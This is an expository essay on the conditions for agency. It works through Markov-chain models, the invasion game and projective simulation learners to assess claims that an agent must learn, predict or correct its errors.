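# Learning, prediction and error correction as conditions for agency in finite-state stochastic models

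## How a finite random process can represent an agent

In the broadest sense, an agent is a system that receives something from its surroundings and acts on them. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what else agency requires. Some have proposed that an agent must learn about its environment or itself, others that it must predict what will happen, and others that it must correct its errors. These proposals are hard to compare in ordinary language because "learn", "predict" and "correct" each cover such a wide range of cases. One remedy is to restate the proposals for very small random processes with finitely many states, where one can write down every state and probability and check whether a given process meets each condition.

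Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, studies small processes with fixed laws because they raise the same philosophical puzzle as the physical world. If the laws of physics settle everything that happens, it is unclear what remains for an agent to make happen, yet a region of space with a person in it seems to differ from one without. He sees no need for complicated processes until the simple ones have proved insufficient. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses a simple model for the more practical reason that one can watch an artificial system acquire its behaviour step by step, which thought experiments about single actions do not allow. He grants that some features of such a model may be artifacts of its simplicity, and this caution applies to every example below.

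### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The usual picture is a frog jumping between lily pads, which the textbook chapter *Markov Chains* credits to R. A. Howard. In the version that Leskelä (2012), in *Frog in a lily pond*, computes, there are two pads. A frog on the east pad jumps west with probability 0.2 on any given day, and a frog on the west pad jumps east with probability 0.1. Those two numbers fill the whole transition table, the fixed list of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state:

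| Today | East tomorrow | West tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| West | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the frog must be on one of the pads the next day. Suppose it starts in the east. After one day it is there with probability 0.8. After two days the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, because the frog may have stayed put twice or left and come back. After $t$ days the probability is $\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot 0.7^t$. The second term shrinks by a factor of 0.7 every day, so the starting pad matters less over time, and in the long run the frog spends a third of its days in the east wherever it began.

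A Markov chain can represent memory, even though the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state. Imagine a frog that moves between two lily pads and is more likely to jump today if it jumped yesterday. Its position alone is not a Markov chain, because two frogs on the same pad can have different chances of jumping. But if the state includes both the position and whether the frog jumped yesterday, the four resulting states form a Markov chain. Any part of the past that makes a difference can be included in the state this way, though the transition table gets longer. Every system with memory described below relies on this method.

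### The invasion game

The running example is a small game from *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011). A wall has a row of evenly spaced doors, and an attacker and a defender face each other at one of them. The attacker shows a sign, disappears, and reappears at the next door to the left or right, and the defender must get there first. At the start, the defender can distinguish the signs but does not know what they mean.

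Mautner, Makmal and colleagues (2013) use the simplest form of the game as their first test case in *Projective simulation for classical learning agents*. It has two signs (a left and a right arrow) and two moves (one step left, one step right). A defender receives a reward only if it blocks the attacker. They play the game with at least 10,000 identical defenders at once and record the share that block in each round, so an efficiency of 0.85 means 8,500 blocks out of 10,000. The defenders run on projective simulation, a learning model in which a percept starts a random walk through a network of remembered items. The walk ends in an action, and rewarded steps become more probable.

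Briegel and De las Cuevas at first require that the signs keep their meaning for longer than the defender needs to learn it. They relax this requirement once, at round 250, when the attacker swaps the meanings of the two arrows and what the defender has learned sends it the wrong way. Later work has made the game harder in other ways. *Multi-Excitation Projective Simulation with a Many-Body Physics Inspired Inductive Bias* (2024) includes a variant called the *Deceptive Invasion Game*, in which the percept has several components. If the first two add up to an even number, the attacker goes to the door it indicates, and if the sum is odd, it goes to the next door over. The deception is fairly mild because the defender can see the parity, so a fixed table that matched each percept with the right door would block the attacker every time.

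The changing invasion game, constructed here for illustration, helps with the questions about agency because no percept in it reveals the answer. A round goes as follows.

1. The attacker picks left or right by a fair coin toss and shows an arrow. Under the *straight* rule the arrow points where the attacker will go, and under the *crossed* rule it points the other way.
2. The defender chooses a move. With probability 0.1 the move comes out reversed, as if the defender had slipped.
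3. The defender finds out whether it blocked the attacker, and nothing else.
4. With probability 0.05 the rule flips before the next round.

Like the frog, the rule is a two-state Markov chain, with a 0.05 probability of switching in either direction each round. It switches once every 20 rounds on average and is straight half the time in the long run. The rule in force now will also be in force $k$ rounds later with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 0.9^k$. This falls from 0.95 after one round to about 0.67 after ten and about 0.56 after twenty, so old experience gradually becomes less informative about the current rule.

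Slips make failures ambiguous. Suppose a defender knew the rule in the last round, acted on it again in this one, and let the attacker through. Either the rule flipped and the defender moved as intended (probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045), or the rule stayed the same and the defender slipped (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095). So about two in three such failures are slips, in which the defender read the arrows correctly.

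There is also an upper limit on how often a defender can block. A defender that identifies the current rule correctly with probability $g$ blocks with probability $0.9g+0.1(1-g)=0.1+0.8g$. Knowing the current rule for certain would give 0.9, but no defender can know it for certain because the rule may have just flipped. Even a defender that was certain of the previous round's rule would identify the current one with probability only 0.95, and so would block with probability 0.86.

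### Defender and attacker in one chain

So far the chain describes only the attacker's side. To represent an agent, we need a joint chain, which is a Markov chain whose state includes both the system's internal state $m$ and the state $e$ of its environment. Biehl calls this setup the perception-action loop. His basic version has two processes, environment and memory, and the next state of each depends on the present states of both. The joint transition probability is then the product $P(e'\mid e,m)\,P(m'\mid e,m)$, where the prime marks the next moment.

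Biehl recovers percepts and actions from that product, although they do not appear in it. Two environment states count as the same percept if they have exactly the same effect on the memory's next state, and two memory states count as the same action if they have exactly the same effect on the environment's next state. Biehl proves that adding these percepts and actions to the chain as extra variables does not change any of the probabilities for memory and environment, so they only describe how the two already influence each other.

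For a game in turns it is handier to have the steps in order. A turn, for Ried, Müller and Briegel (2019), in *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency*, consists of perception, deliberation, action and in general a reward. In the invasion game the percept comes in two parts, the sign $s$ before the move and the result $r$ after it. With $a$ for the chosen action, the probability of a whole round is

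$$P(s,a,r,m',e'\mid e,m)=O(s\mid e)\;\pi(a\mid s,m)\;R(r\mid e,a)\;U(m'\mid m,s,a,r)\;T(e'\mid e,a).$$

Adding this up over all signs, actions and results gives the probability of passing from $(e,m)$ to $(e',m')$, which is one entry in the transition table of the joint chain. Three of the factors belong to the environment. In the changing game $e$ consists of the rule in force and the attacker's coming direction, so it has four values. $O$ produces the arrow that fits them. $R$ gives a block with probability 0.9 if the chosen move matches the attacker's direction and with probability 0.1 if it does not. $T$ flips the rule with probability 0.05 and tosses the coin for the next attack. (The action drops out of $T$ here: the defender can find out about the rule but cannot influence it.)

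The other two factors belong to the defender, with $\pi$ picking the move and $U$ updating the internal state based on what happened. A defender with one bit of memory, set to either "go with the arrow" or "go against it", has two internal states, so the joint chain has 4 × 2 = 8 states and its transition table has 64 entries. The example is kept this small so that the table can be written out by hand.

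Some models specify only the environment and leave the agent's choices open. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) uses a controllable Markov chain, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition table for each action. One of its test environments is a maze of 36 rooms with four noisy moves. The agent freely chooses which table applies at each step. If its action probabilities in each room are fixed, averaging the tables with those probabilities as weights gives an ordinary Markov chain. The agent's task is easier than the defender's in one respect, because the agent always observes which state it is in.

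In all of these models, the modeller decides beforehand which variables belong to the agent and which to the world. Finding that boundary in an unlabelled chain is a separate, hard problem.

### Policies and histories

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each percept or history. Briegel and De las Cuevas distinguish an external from an internal description of it. The external description is the set of probabilities $P^{(t)}(a\mid s)$ of action $a$ given sign $s$, which may change with time $t$. The internal description connects these probabilities to the state of the agent's memory and explains how experience produced that state.

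An observer who sees only the arrows and the one-bit defender's moves will notice its policy change from going with the arrow to going against it. An observer who can also read the bit sees a single table, $\pi(a\mid s,m)$, that never changes. Both descriptions are correct, but which of them should determine whether the defender has *learned* anything is disputed.

Nobody disputes that the defender can be history-dependent, meaning that its present output depends on past percepts as well as the latest one. The test is to find two histories that end in the same arrow but give different probabilities for the next move. Briegel and De las Cuevas treat a policy that depends on $t$ as a sign of memory, which seems right for the agents they have in mind but is a little too broad as a general test. A device with a built-in timer could switch between two readings of the arrows every hundred rounds,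 and its policy would change with $t$ even though no percept had ever affected that policy.

History-dependence in the defender does not stop the joint chain from being a Markov chain. The past acts on the next move only through $m$, and $m$ is part of the present state. With finitely many internal states, the defender sorts all possible histories, however long, into finitely many classes and treats the members of a class alike. (Projective simulation is not quite finite in this sense, since the weights in its network can take endlessly many values. A strictly finite version has to round them, as a computer that runs the model does anyway.)

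### A defender without memory

Now take the internal state away. A defender without memory has one internal state, so the results of earlier rounds leave no trace, and its policy can depend only on the arrow in front of it. Let $f$ be the probability that it goes the way the arrow points. Under the straight rule it has then read the sign correctly with probability $f$, and under the crossed rule with probability $1-f$. In the long run each rule is in force half the time, independently of which arrow the attacker shows, so the defender reads the rule correctly with probability

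$$\tfrac12 f+\tfrac12(1-f)=\tfrac12.$$

The $f$ cancels, so a defender that always follows the arrow, one that never does and one that tosses a coin all block half the attacks. If the defender treats left and right arrows differently, the same calculation applies to each arrow separately. Slips don't change this result either, since 0.1 + 0.8 × ½ = ½.

They do differ in the short run. If the game opens under the straight rule, the arrow-follower is certain to be right in the first round, and its advantage then fades at the rate computed above. Räz describes the same effect in the older version of the game, which has a single swap at round 250. A defender hard-wired to follow the arrow blocks everything before the swap and nothing afterwards, while a purely random defender's success rate stays at 0.5 throughout.

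So in the changing game, a defender must be history-dependent to block more than half the attacks in the long run, but history-dependence isn't enough. A defender that always moves in the direction of the previous round's arrow passes the test for history-dependence, because its output depends on a past percept. It still blocks only half the attacks, because the previous arrow carries no information about where the attacker is going now.

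### What kind of condition, and for what

That example illustrates the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions, which matters throughout the debate about agency. A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the thing always occurs with it. In the changing game, history-dependence is necessary but not sufficient for beating one half. Räz holds that learning is necessary for agency, and that history-dependence is necessary but not sufficient for learning. On his view, then, a system must be history-dependent to be an agent, but history-dependence doesn't guarantee that it is one.

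The conditions for being an agent differ from the conditions for doing well in a given environment. In the original game with constant signs, the hard-wired defender blocks every attack from the first round on, but Räz denies it even rudimentary agency, because its designers fixed everything it does. Conversely, a defender that has learned the signs well does much worse than chance just after the swap, and it would be odd to say that it stops being an agent for those rounds. The calculation for the memoryless defender is therefore a result about success. It supports a claim about agency only with a further premise, for instance that an agent must be able to cope with a changing world.

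Authors also mean different things by "agent". Ried and colleagues point out that a model in the swarm literature counts as "agent-based" if it represents the members of the swarm as separate entities. They want a strictly stronger notion, with explicit percepts and actions, an internal mechanism for choosing between actions, and the capacity to modify that mechanism through experience. Briegel and De las Cuevas start from the standard scheme in artificial intelligence, which requires only sensors, actuators and a program that connects them, so a thermostat qualifies. Biehl follows work that defines agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and simple living organisms are enough for his purposes. Räz calls his notion thin because it requires neither reasons nor explicit intentions, but it does require control that the system has acquired for itself, which excludes the thermostat.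 Philosophers with the thickest notions reserve the word for persons, or for beings that are conscious or act for reasons.

Some of the disagreements about learning, prediction and error correction come from this range of meanings of "agent". Two people can agree on every fact about a thermostat and still disagree about whether it is an agent. A requirement that seems plausible for a deliberating person, such as having information about one's own future behaviour, may seem absurd for a system that is an agent only in the thinnest sense.

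"Error correction" can also mean three different things. Goal correction is acting to reduce the distance between the present state and a target state, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Belief correction is changing an internal state after a prediction or guess has failed, as when a defender lets an attacker through and then reverses how it reads the arrows. Memory protection is keeping stored information intact despite random disturbance, usually by redundancy, as when a defender stores three copies of its one bit and uses the majority value.

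## The claim that an agent must learn

Räz reaches his claim that agents must learn by way of control. When a person steers a toy car by remote control, the car's movements are the person's doing, and nobody would credit the car with them. An agent, he assumes, must itself control what it does. His argument has three premises:

1. An agent has control over its actions.
2. A system has control over an action only if the mechanism that leads to the action is its own.
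3. A system can make a mechanism its own only by learning.

Together, the premises imply that nothing can be an agent without having learned, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

Räz assumes without argument that agency requires control. He admits that philosophers disagree about what control is, but thinks its absence is easier to recognise, because one can usually point to whoever or whatever has control instead. He therefore works mostly by comparison with systems that clearly lack it. His requirement that the mechanism be the system's own is a weaker version of the familiar idea that a person's action is their own if the reasons for it are their own. Projective simulation represents no reasons or intentions, so he requires only that whatever produces the behaviour belong to the system.

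The premise that an agent must learn is the contentious one. The first example given is the reader, who is said to have become an agent after birth by acting on the world and finding out how it responded. On this account, learning need not result in success, because a person can learn something and then disregard it. A device can also succeed without learning anything.

### Its origin in the debate about free will

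The appeal to learning comes from an earlier argument about projective simulation. Briegel and Müller (2025) have since developed this theme at book length in *Projective Simulation in Action*. They address the dilemma that a supposed agent makes no difference if the past fixes everything that happens, while events that happen by chance seem to be nobody's doing.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen strengthened the part of the dilemma about chance with a thought experiment. Suppose someone could rewind the world to the moment before a defender moves and let it run again a thousand times. If the defender goes left in about 700 of the runs and right in the others, its actual move looks like the outcome of a lottery with a 0.7 chance of "left", and it is hard to see what the defender contributed.

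Briegel and Müller answer that the random steps take place in the defender's own memory, and that the 0.7 results from what the defender did earlier and which of its moves succeeded. As Räz reports their view, projective simulation should count as an agent because the memory that generates its output comes from its own learning history.

Räz keeps the appeal to history but wants his thesis to hold whether or not the world is deterministic. A computer can run projective simulation in either case. He can cite a similar idea from Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who thinks free will is compatible with determinism. Dennett describes designers gradually handing control to an artificial agent as it acquires reasons of its own. Briegel and Müller, by contrast, treat indeterminism as a key resource for agency in general. People on opposite sides of the free will debate therefore give learning a role,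 which is some reason to examine it separately.

### The learning rule

In the invasion game, the simplest projective simulation has one node for each arrow and one for each move. Four connections link the arrows to the moves, and each has a weight $h(s,a)$. When the defender sees arrow $s$, it picks move $a$ with probability

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}h(s,a')}.$$

All the weights start at 1, so at first the defender moves at random. After every round, each weight changes according to the rule

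$$h_{t+1}(s,a)=h_t(s,a)-\gamma\,[h_t(s,a)-1]+\lambda_t(s,a).$$

Here $\lambda_t(s,a)$ is the reward, which is 1 for the connection the defender just used if the move blocked the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The damping $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, pulls every weight back towards its starting value, so the defender gradually forgets.

Suppose the attacker shows the right arrow three times in a row, and each time the defender happens to move right and block. The connection between the right arrow and moving right then changes as follows, while the competing weight stays at 1.

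| Rewarded moves | Weight, no damping | Probability of going right | Weight, damping 0.1 | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.71 | 0.79 |

Damping makes no difference to the first update because there is nothing to forget yet. On the second update, it subtracts a tenth of the weight's excess over 1, which gives 2 − 0.1 + 1 = 2.9, and the third gives 2.9 − 0.19 + 1 = 3.71. If the rewards continued forever, the damped weight would level off at 11 and the probability at 11/12, or about 0.92. Without damping, the weight would keep growing and the probability would approach 1.

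In a real game the ceiling is lower, because the weight also shrinks in rounds when the attacker shows the other arrow. Briegel and De las Cuevas derive an approximate formula for the level at which a defender settles when the two arrows alternate. It gives about 0.96 for damping of 0.02 and about 0.83 for damping of 0.1, though they say the approximation holds only when damping is small.

The rule strengthens one connection when the defender blocks an attack and none when a move fails. Without damping, a failed move leaves all four weights unchanged, so the defender learns only from its successes. Briegel and De las Cuevas chose this rule for its simplicity and say that others would have worked equally well.

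### What happens when the signs change

Briegel and De las Cuevas simulated 1,000 defenders for each of several damping values and inverted the arrows at round 250. In the curve Räz picks out, the defenders' success rate falls from above 90% just before the inversion to below 10% just after it, then eventually returns to its old level. Defenders with more damping never do as well in a constant game, but they recover faster.

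An undamped defender adapts slowly to the inversion because its old weights persist. If it has earned 100 rewards for going right at the right arrow, its weights there are 101 for right and 1 for left, so after the inversion it picks the correct move with probability 1/102. Failures do not change the weights, so its first success takes about 102 encounters with that arrow on average. With damping, the old weight's excess over 1 halves in about 34 rounds at damping of 0.02 and in about 7 rounds at 0.1, unless new rewards build it up again.

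In the changing invasion game, where the rule flips every 20 rounds on average, an undamped defender would do no better in the long run than one without memory. Rewards accumulate under both rules, and as the weights grow, each new reward shifts the probabilities less. The policy gradually stops changing, and a fixed policy blocks half the attacks. A damped defender keeps responding to recent rewards, so it can continue to block more than half. But the gain is probably small for a learner that, by Räz's estimate, takes about 100 rounds to reach its best performance in the original game.

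### Four defenders compared

Räz compares the learner with the hard-wired and random defenders, and also with an "improved hard-wired" one. This defender tries one of the two moves when it first sees an arrow. If the move succeeds, the defender repeats it whenever that arrow comes up. If the move fails, the defender switches to the other one the next time.

| Defender | Before the inversion | After the inversion | A candidate agent for Räz? |
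|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired | always blocks | never blocks | no |
| Random | blocks half the time | blocks half the time | no |
| Learning | rises from half to over 90% | falls below 10%, then recovers | yes, in a rudimentary sense |
| Improved hard-wired | fails at most once per arrow | fails once per arrow | no |

He argues by elimination about the learner. In the first round, its designers have fixed everything that contributes to the move except the output of a random generator, so the move isn't an action. After some training, the defender has weights that come from its interactions with the attacker. Its designers did not choose these weights, and they aren't random either, so he concludes that they are "up to" the model and is willing to call them its simple reasons for moving as it does.

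The improved hard-wired defender is the hardest case for Räz. It makes at most two mistakes before the inversion and two after it, which is far better than the learner. It is also history-dependent, and Räz grants that it learns in a weak sense. He still denies that it has even rudimentary agency, because its designers foresaw what could happen and stored a response to every possible history. He therefore also requires that experience change the mechanism that produces the action. A fixed mechanism that takes past percepts as additional input isn't enough. Ried and colleagues make the same distinction between agents that modify their own responses and those that only switch between built-in programmes.

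This requirement is difficult to apply. The designers of the improved defender didn't decide which move it now makes when it sees a right arrow. That depends on what happened when it last saw one, much as the learner's weights depend on its earlier rewards. Räz needs a reason to call the learner's new weights a new mechanism but the improved defender's new setting mere data. The learner's update rule is fixed, so his description of the improved defender may also fit the learner. He can't appeal to performance, since the improved defender, which he excludes, plays the game better.

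### Mazes and unfamiliar colours

Räz also makes the practical argument that designers can't anticipate everything once the environment is complicated enough. He illustrates it with a maze in which Melnikov, Makmal and Briegel tested projective simulation. The maze has 6 by 9 cells, some of them walls, which leaves 46 positions. At each step the learner sees its coordinates and moves up, down, left or right. Walking into a wall counts as a step but leaves the learner where it was. The shortest path to the goal takes 14 steps, and the learner gets a reward only when it reaches the goal.

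Such a late reward is a problem for the update rule because most of the moves that led to the goal are long past. Melnikov and his co-authors solved this with a mechanism they call glow. A connection starts to glow with strength 1 when the learner uses it, and the glow fades by a fixed proportion $\eta$ at each step. When the reward arrives, each connection receives an amount proportional to its remaining glow. With $\eta=0.07$, the best value for this maze, the last move gets the full reward, the first move of a 14-step path gets about 39% of it, and a move made 100 steps earlier gets less than a thousandth.

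The results are averages over 10,000 learners, with damping set to zero because the maze never changes. The learners were not given the path, and at first they needed several hundred steps to find the goal. After training they needed about 15. Their performance depended heavily on $\eta$, which sets how quickly the glow fades. Without fading, the learners still needed 842 steps after 100 trials, because the reward strengthened all the aimless moves of the first attempt along with the useful ones. If the glow vanished after one step, they could learn only the last move.

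Räz contrasts these learners with a hard-wired device that searches the maze systematically and then looks up the shortest path to the goal in a table. On an open square grid with $n^2$ cells, the table needs $n^2-1$ paths, one for each possible goal. If any cell can contain a wall, the number of mazes grows exponentially with the number of cells. With 54 cells there are $2^{54}$ arrangements of walls, or about 18 quadrillion. In many of them no path reaches the goal, but the rest are still too many for a designer to store a path for each.

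The memory problem is a good argument against tables but a weaker one for learning in Räz's sense. A device could record the walls it bumps into and compute a shortest path from this map with a standard search procedure, which takes little memory. The procedure would never change, so by Räz's standard the device would be history-dependent but would not learn in the right way. He says the memory problem arises for naive, brute-force designs. The maze gives designers a reason to build systems that gather information as they go, but they could have that reason even if learning were not necessary for agency.

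His other example concerns generalisation. In a version of the invasion game with coloured arrows, the basic learner has to learn the meanings of a red and a green right arrow separately. Briegel and De las Cuevas trained defenders on red arrows and switched to blue ones at round 200, and the defenders had to learn again from the beginning. When the modellers added connections between arrows of the same shape, a walk that began at a blue arrow could pass through the familiar red one, and the defenders learned faster.

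Melnikov and colleagues went further and let the network add nodes. Whenever a new percept resembles an old one, the model adds a node for what they have in common, such as "green, any direction" or "right, any colour". They tested it on a simulated driver who sees coloured arrows and must either drive or stop. For the first 1,000 rounds the reward depended on the colour, and for the next 1,000 the meanings of the colours were reversed. The reward then depended on the arrow's direction alone, and in the last phase the driver was rewarded for driving, whatever it saw. In each phase, strong connections typically formed through the nodes that mattered for the reward.

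In the most extreme test, each arrow points in one of four directions and has a colour that appears only once. The basic learner never sees the same percept twice, so it can't use what it has learned and moves correctly a quarter of the time. A learner that generalises can connect the direction with the right move and ignore the colour. For Räz, this ability to generalise makes the difference between agency and its absence. He says the scenario is less contrived than it looks, because nobody in real life encounters exactly the same situation twice.

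The difference in success may be modest, though. Under the rules as Melnikov and colleagues describe them, every new percept starts with equally weighted connections to the four moves, to the node for its direction and to a node that covers all percepts. Even if the direction node has become perfectly reliable, the walk goes there first in only one case out of six, and in the others the learner is in effect guessing. Without damping, its long-run success rate is therefore

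$$\tfrac16\cdot 1+\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac14=0.375.$$

This is clearly better than 0.25, but the learner still fails most of the time. Räz could reply that it only matters whether experience can affect the learner's moves at all, and here it does. That seems right on his view, but it again separates the claim about agency from the claim that learning is needed to cope.

### Why speed could matter

Räz thinks that even the speed of learning can determine whether something is an agent. In the simulations so far, the environment pauses until the defender has chosen its move. But the environment might not pause, and one defender might take 300 times as long to deliberate as another. In a game where the basic learner needs about 100 rounds to learn the signs, and the signs change meaning after 250, the slow defender would then not finish its first move before the change. If the environment keeps changing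 and never returns to an earlier state, the slow defender will never learn anything. In his view it will never act either, even though the two defenders would behave identically in a game that paused for each move.

He suggests that other learners could cause the changes. If a teacher rewards only the pupil who answers first, the slower pupils may get no rewards and so learn nothing, while the fastest gets even faster. He also mentions work by Paparo and colleagues, who found that a quantum version of projective simulation can learn quadratically faster than an ordinary one.

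A simulation by Briegel and De las Cuevas shows how deliberation time can interfere with learning. They gave some defenders very strong connections between arrows of the same shape, so the random walk could jump back and forth between a red and a blue arrow for a long time before it reached a move. When they imposed a time limit, these defenders often reached the door too late and got no reward, even if they had chosen the right door. In the long run, they performed much worse than defenders with weaker connections. But some extra deliberation can help. In another experiment, defenders could repeat the walk once before acting if the move they reached had no recent record of success. If a single walk finds the right move with probability 2/3, and memory marks that move as successful, two attempts find it with probability $1-(1/3)^2=8/9$.

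A defender that deliberates too long can miss the feedback it would need to learn, but it is less clear whether it also stops being an agent. The slow defender would learn in a slower world, and the basic learner would learn in a world where colours recurred. Räz calls the basic learner a "potential agent" for this reason. This usage makes agency depend partly on the environment a system has been in. A critic could equally say that the slow defender has the ability to learn but never gets the opportunity, and that the ability is what matters for agency.

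### Whose weights are they?

Räz infers by elimination that the trained weights are up to the model, because neither its designers nor chance determined them. This overlooks the attacker, which also had a large part in determining them. In the constant game, every undamped defender ends up almost always following the arrows, however its first rounds went. An engineer who wanted a defender that follows arrows could write the connections by hand or train it against a suitable attacker for a few hundred rounds. It is hard to see why the training would make the policy the defender's own if the engineer chose the attacker for this purpose.

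Räz might answer that a trained defender, unlike a hard-wired one, can still change if the signs do. This is true, but it makes ownership depend on the ability to keep learning, whereas the original idea was that a system comes to own a mechanism through its past. A system can lose that ability after it has learned. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories and yet can plainly act on what she learned long ago. An engineer could likewise switch off the update rule in a trained defender. Its weights would still be its own if ownership depends on its past, but not if ownership depends on the ability to keep learning.

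The designers also wrote the learning rule. They chose the four connections, the starting weights, the damping and the size of the reward, and in the maze a poor choice of $\eta$ was enough to ruin the result. If a mechanism belongs to its designers whenever they wrote it, the learning rule belongs to them, and perhaps so does whatever it produces. The system could learn its learning rule, but it would need another rule to do that, and at some point there must be a rule it didn't learn. So either a system can come to own something through a mechanism that isn't its own, or learning can't be the source of ownership. Räz has to accept the first option, which is reasonable (people don't choose how their brains learn either), but it means that he can't dismiss a system merely because its behaviour goes back to something others built.

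### Inborn behaviour

Many animals do things they never learned to do. A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the water without practice, and most people would say that it is doing something, unlike a shell that the tide carries down the beach. On Räz's thesis, the hatchling's first crawl isn't an action.

Ried and colleagues make the problem more precise by building both a learning and a pre-set version of their locust model. The locusts move around a ring of 80 blocks and perceive whether the neighbours within five blocks are mostly going their way or the opposite way. Each locust then either carries on or turns round. In the pre-set version, the modellers fixed the weights by hand. In their main simulations with this version, a locust that faces a strong opposing flow turns round with probability 31/32. In the learning version, all weights start at 1, and a locust earns a reward when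 it ends its turn moving with the majority of its neighbours.

Both versions reproduce the pattern biologists see in real swarms. Groups of 10 move in disorder, groups of 40 line up but occasionally reverse direction, and groups of 70 keep the same direction for long periods. The learners acquire their responses within roughly a hundred steps, and their individual habits differ a little from the pre-set ones. They are better at keeping their direction when they move with the crowd than at turning round when they move against it, because once the group is aligned they rarely meet an opposing flow and get little practice at turning. The swarm-level features that Ried and colleagues analysed look the same in both versions.

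They count only the learners as agents in their strict sense, but they also point out that real locusts don't learn new rules when they begin to swarm. Certain stimuli make the locusts switch to rules that had already evolved. In this respect real locusts are closer to the automata than to the learners. If locusts march in a swarm as agents, then either the thesis is false or the locusts must own the mechanism because of other things they have learned.

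Räz holds that each agent has to acquire its own mechanism, so counting evolution as a kind of learning would not save the thesis. The locust's lineage acquired its rules through a long history of success and failure, but the individual locust did not. If the learning of ancestors were enough, a hard-wired defender could also count as having learned, through the experience of its designers.

His test for missing control is also less helpful here. The hard-wired defender seems to lack control because its designers have it, since they wanted it to follow arrows and built it to do so. A locust has no designer, so we can't point to someone else who controls its movements. The cases with designers therefore give little support to the claim that animals don't control their unlearned behaviour.

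### Other sources of ownership

Things other than learning could also make a mechanism a system's own. Some philosophers hold that people own their motives when they endorse them on reflection, wherever the motives came from. This standard is too demanding for locusts and for defenders with four weights, but it suggests that even for people, the origin of a motive might not determine whether they own it. A simple organism might own a mechanism because the mechanism is part of its body and helps keep it alive. A sea turtle would then own its crawling mechanism from the start.

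John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility supports Räz's general approach. They argue that ownership of a mechanism is essentially historical, and they too mention the role of learning in how children come to be responsible. However, moral responsibility is a much stronger notion than the thin agency Räz has in mind, and the history it requires may not be necessary for a locust's turning round to count as agency.

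People who agree that projective simulation is relevant to agency can disagree about which part of it matters. In *Projective Simulation and the Taxonomy of Agency*, Homeyer and Lini (2015) regard the ability to perform projections as its key feature and as central to agency. In the model, a projection is a walk through memory that lets the system try out possible courses of action before acting. Learning supplies the material for these walks, but a system could conceivably be built with memories already in place and use them in the same way. If projection is what makes a system an agent, such a system might be an agent without having learned anything.

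### Control by degrees

Räz anticipates the objection that the learner is too simple and too dependent on its designers. He agrees that it has very little freedom of movement, because its learning is elementary, the outcome is predictable, and the designers fixed both the connections and the learning rule. But he thinks these are shortcomings of degree. The hard-wired and the random defender have no control and can never acquire any, whereas designers can improve on the learner by letting it determine more of its own structure.

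The model that generalises is his main example, since it adds nodes and connections to its own network. Its designers still have to specify colour and direction as the relevant categories, and he notes that Melnikov and colleagues discuss ways to remove this limitation. Briegel and De las Cuevas also sketch how a defender could extend its range of actions. In a two-dimensional version of the game, an attacker that has so far moved only left, right, up and down starts to move diagonally. If a percept often leads the defender's memory to both "up" and "left", the network merges them into a new node for a diagonal move, which the defender did not have before. In *On creative machines and the physical origins of freedom*, Briegel (2012) describes an agent based on projective simulation as having a primitive form of creativity and freedom.

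This reply works well against the charge that the learner is too simple. It also somewhat weakens the objection about the learning rule, because a system can have partial control without having acquired everything about itself. But the degrees of control have to start somewhere, and it is unclear why the improved hard-wired defender should be at zero when the basic learner isn't. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of inborn behaviour. If all control comes from learning, an animal that does something for the first time by instinct has no control over it, however complex the behaviour is. Räz could instead claim that learning is one way to gain control and increases it where it already exists. This is much more plausible, but it would mean that learning is not necessary for agency.

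More recent versions of the model leave even less to the designers. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a timed response task and in a grid where different places can look the same. The agents learned to tell these situations apart using only the accuracy of their own predictions, and could then work out a good policy for reaching any observation the researchers set as a target. The designers no longer had to specify which observations belong to which situation, but they did choose accurate prediction as the standard for sorting them.

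## The claim that an agent must predict its environment

A system can learn without predicting anything. A basic projective simulation agent, for example, strengthens whichever connections led to a reward and does not compute what an action would lead to. Some authors think this leaves out the most important part of agency. On their view, an agent has a model of its environment and acts on the model's predictions.

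### Modelling as the mark of an agent

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti call modelling "the hallmark of agency". They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. They want a definition that physicists can apply without presupposing minds or intentions. They place it between two extremes: the physicist Carlo Rovelli counts every interacting system as an agent, while the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators require a minimal degree of consciousness.

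The simplest modelling only requires a system to sort incoming data into categories and let the result affect what it does next. More complex agents have more complex models. Barzegar and colleagues, following Briegel, describe systems whose models feed back into one another, then systems that also take their own history into account. The most advanced systems construct situations they have never encountered and use them to predict how their next interaction might go.

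The physicist James Hartle described a device that does some of this with a fixed amount of memory. It has a row of registers, each holding a snapshot of the surroundings. When a new snapshot arrives, the oldest drops out and the rest move down one place. One process builds a model from the registers, and another combines the model with the newest snapshot to predict what comes next and choose an action. A defender in the invasion game could work the same way if its registers held the arrows, moves and results of the last few rounds.

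The defenders described so far are simpler and don't need any information about what their moves would cause. The one without memory sorts arrows into left and right and moves accordingly, which seems to be enough for the lowest level of modelling. The defender with one bit of memory also stores some information about the past.

Barzegar and colleagues deny that a particle without parts can be an agent, because nothing in it could give structure to information. But they accept that an electron would count as one if it sorted its interactions by its position and spin, and the result informed its later interactions. They also accept that whether something counts as an agent depends on how it is described. An atom can qualify if a physicist treats it as a collection of particles, but not if she treats it as a single unit.

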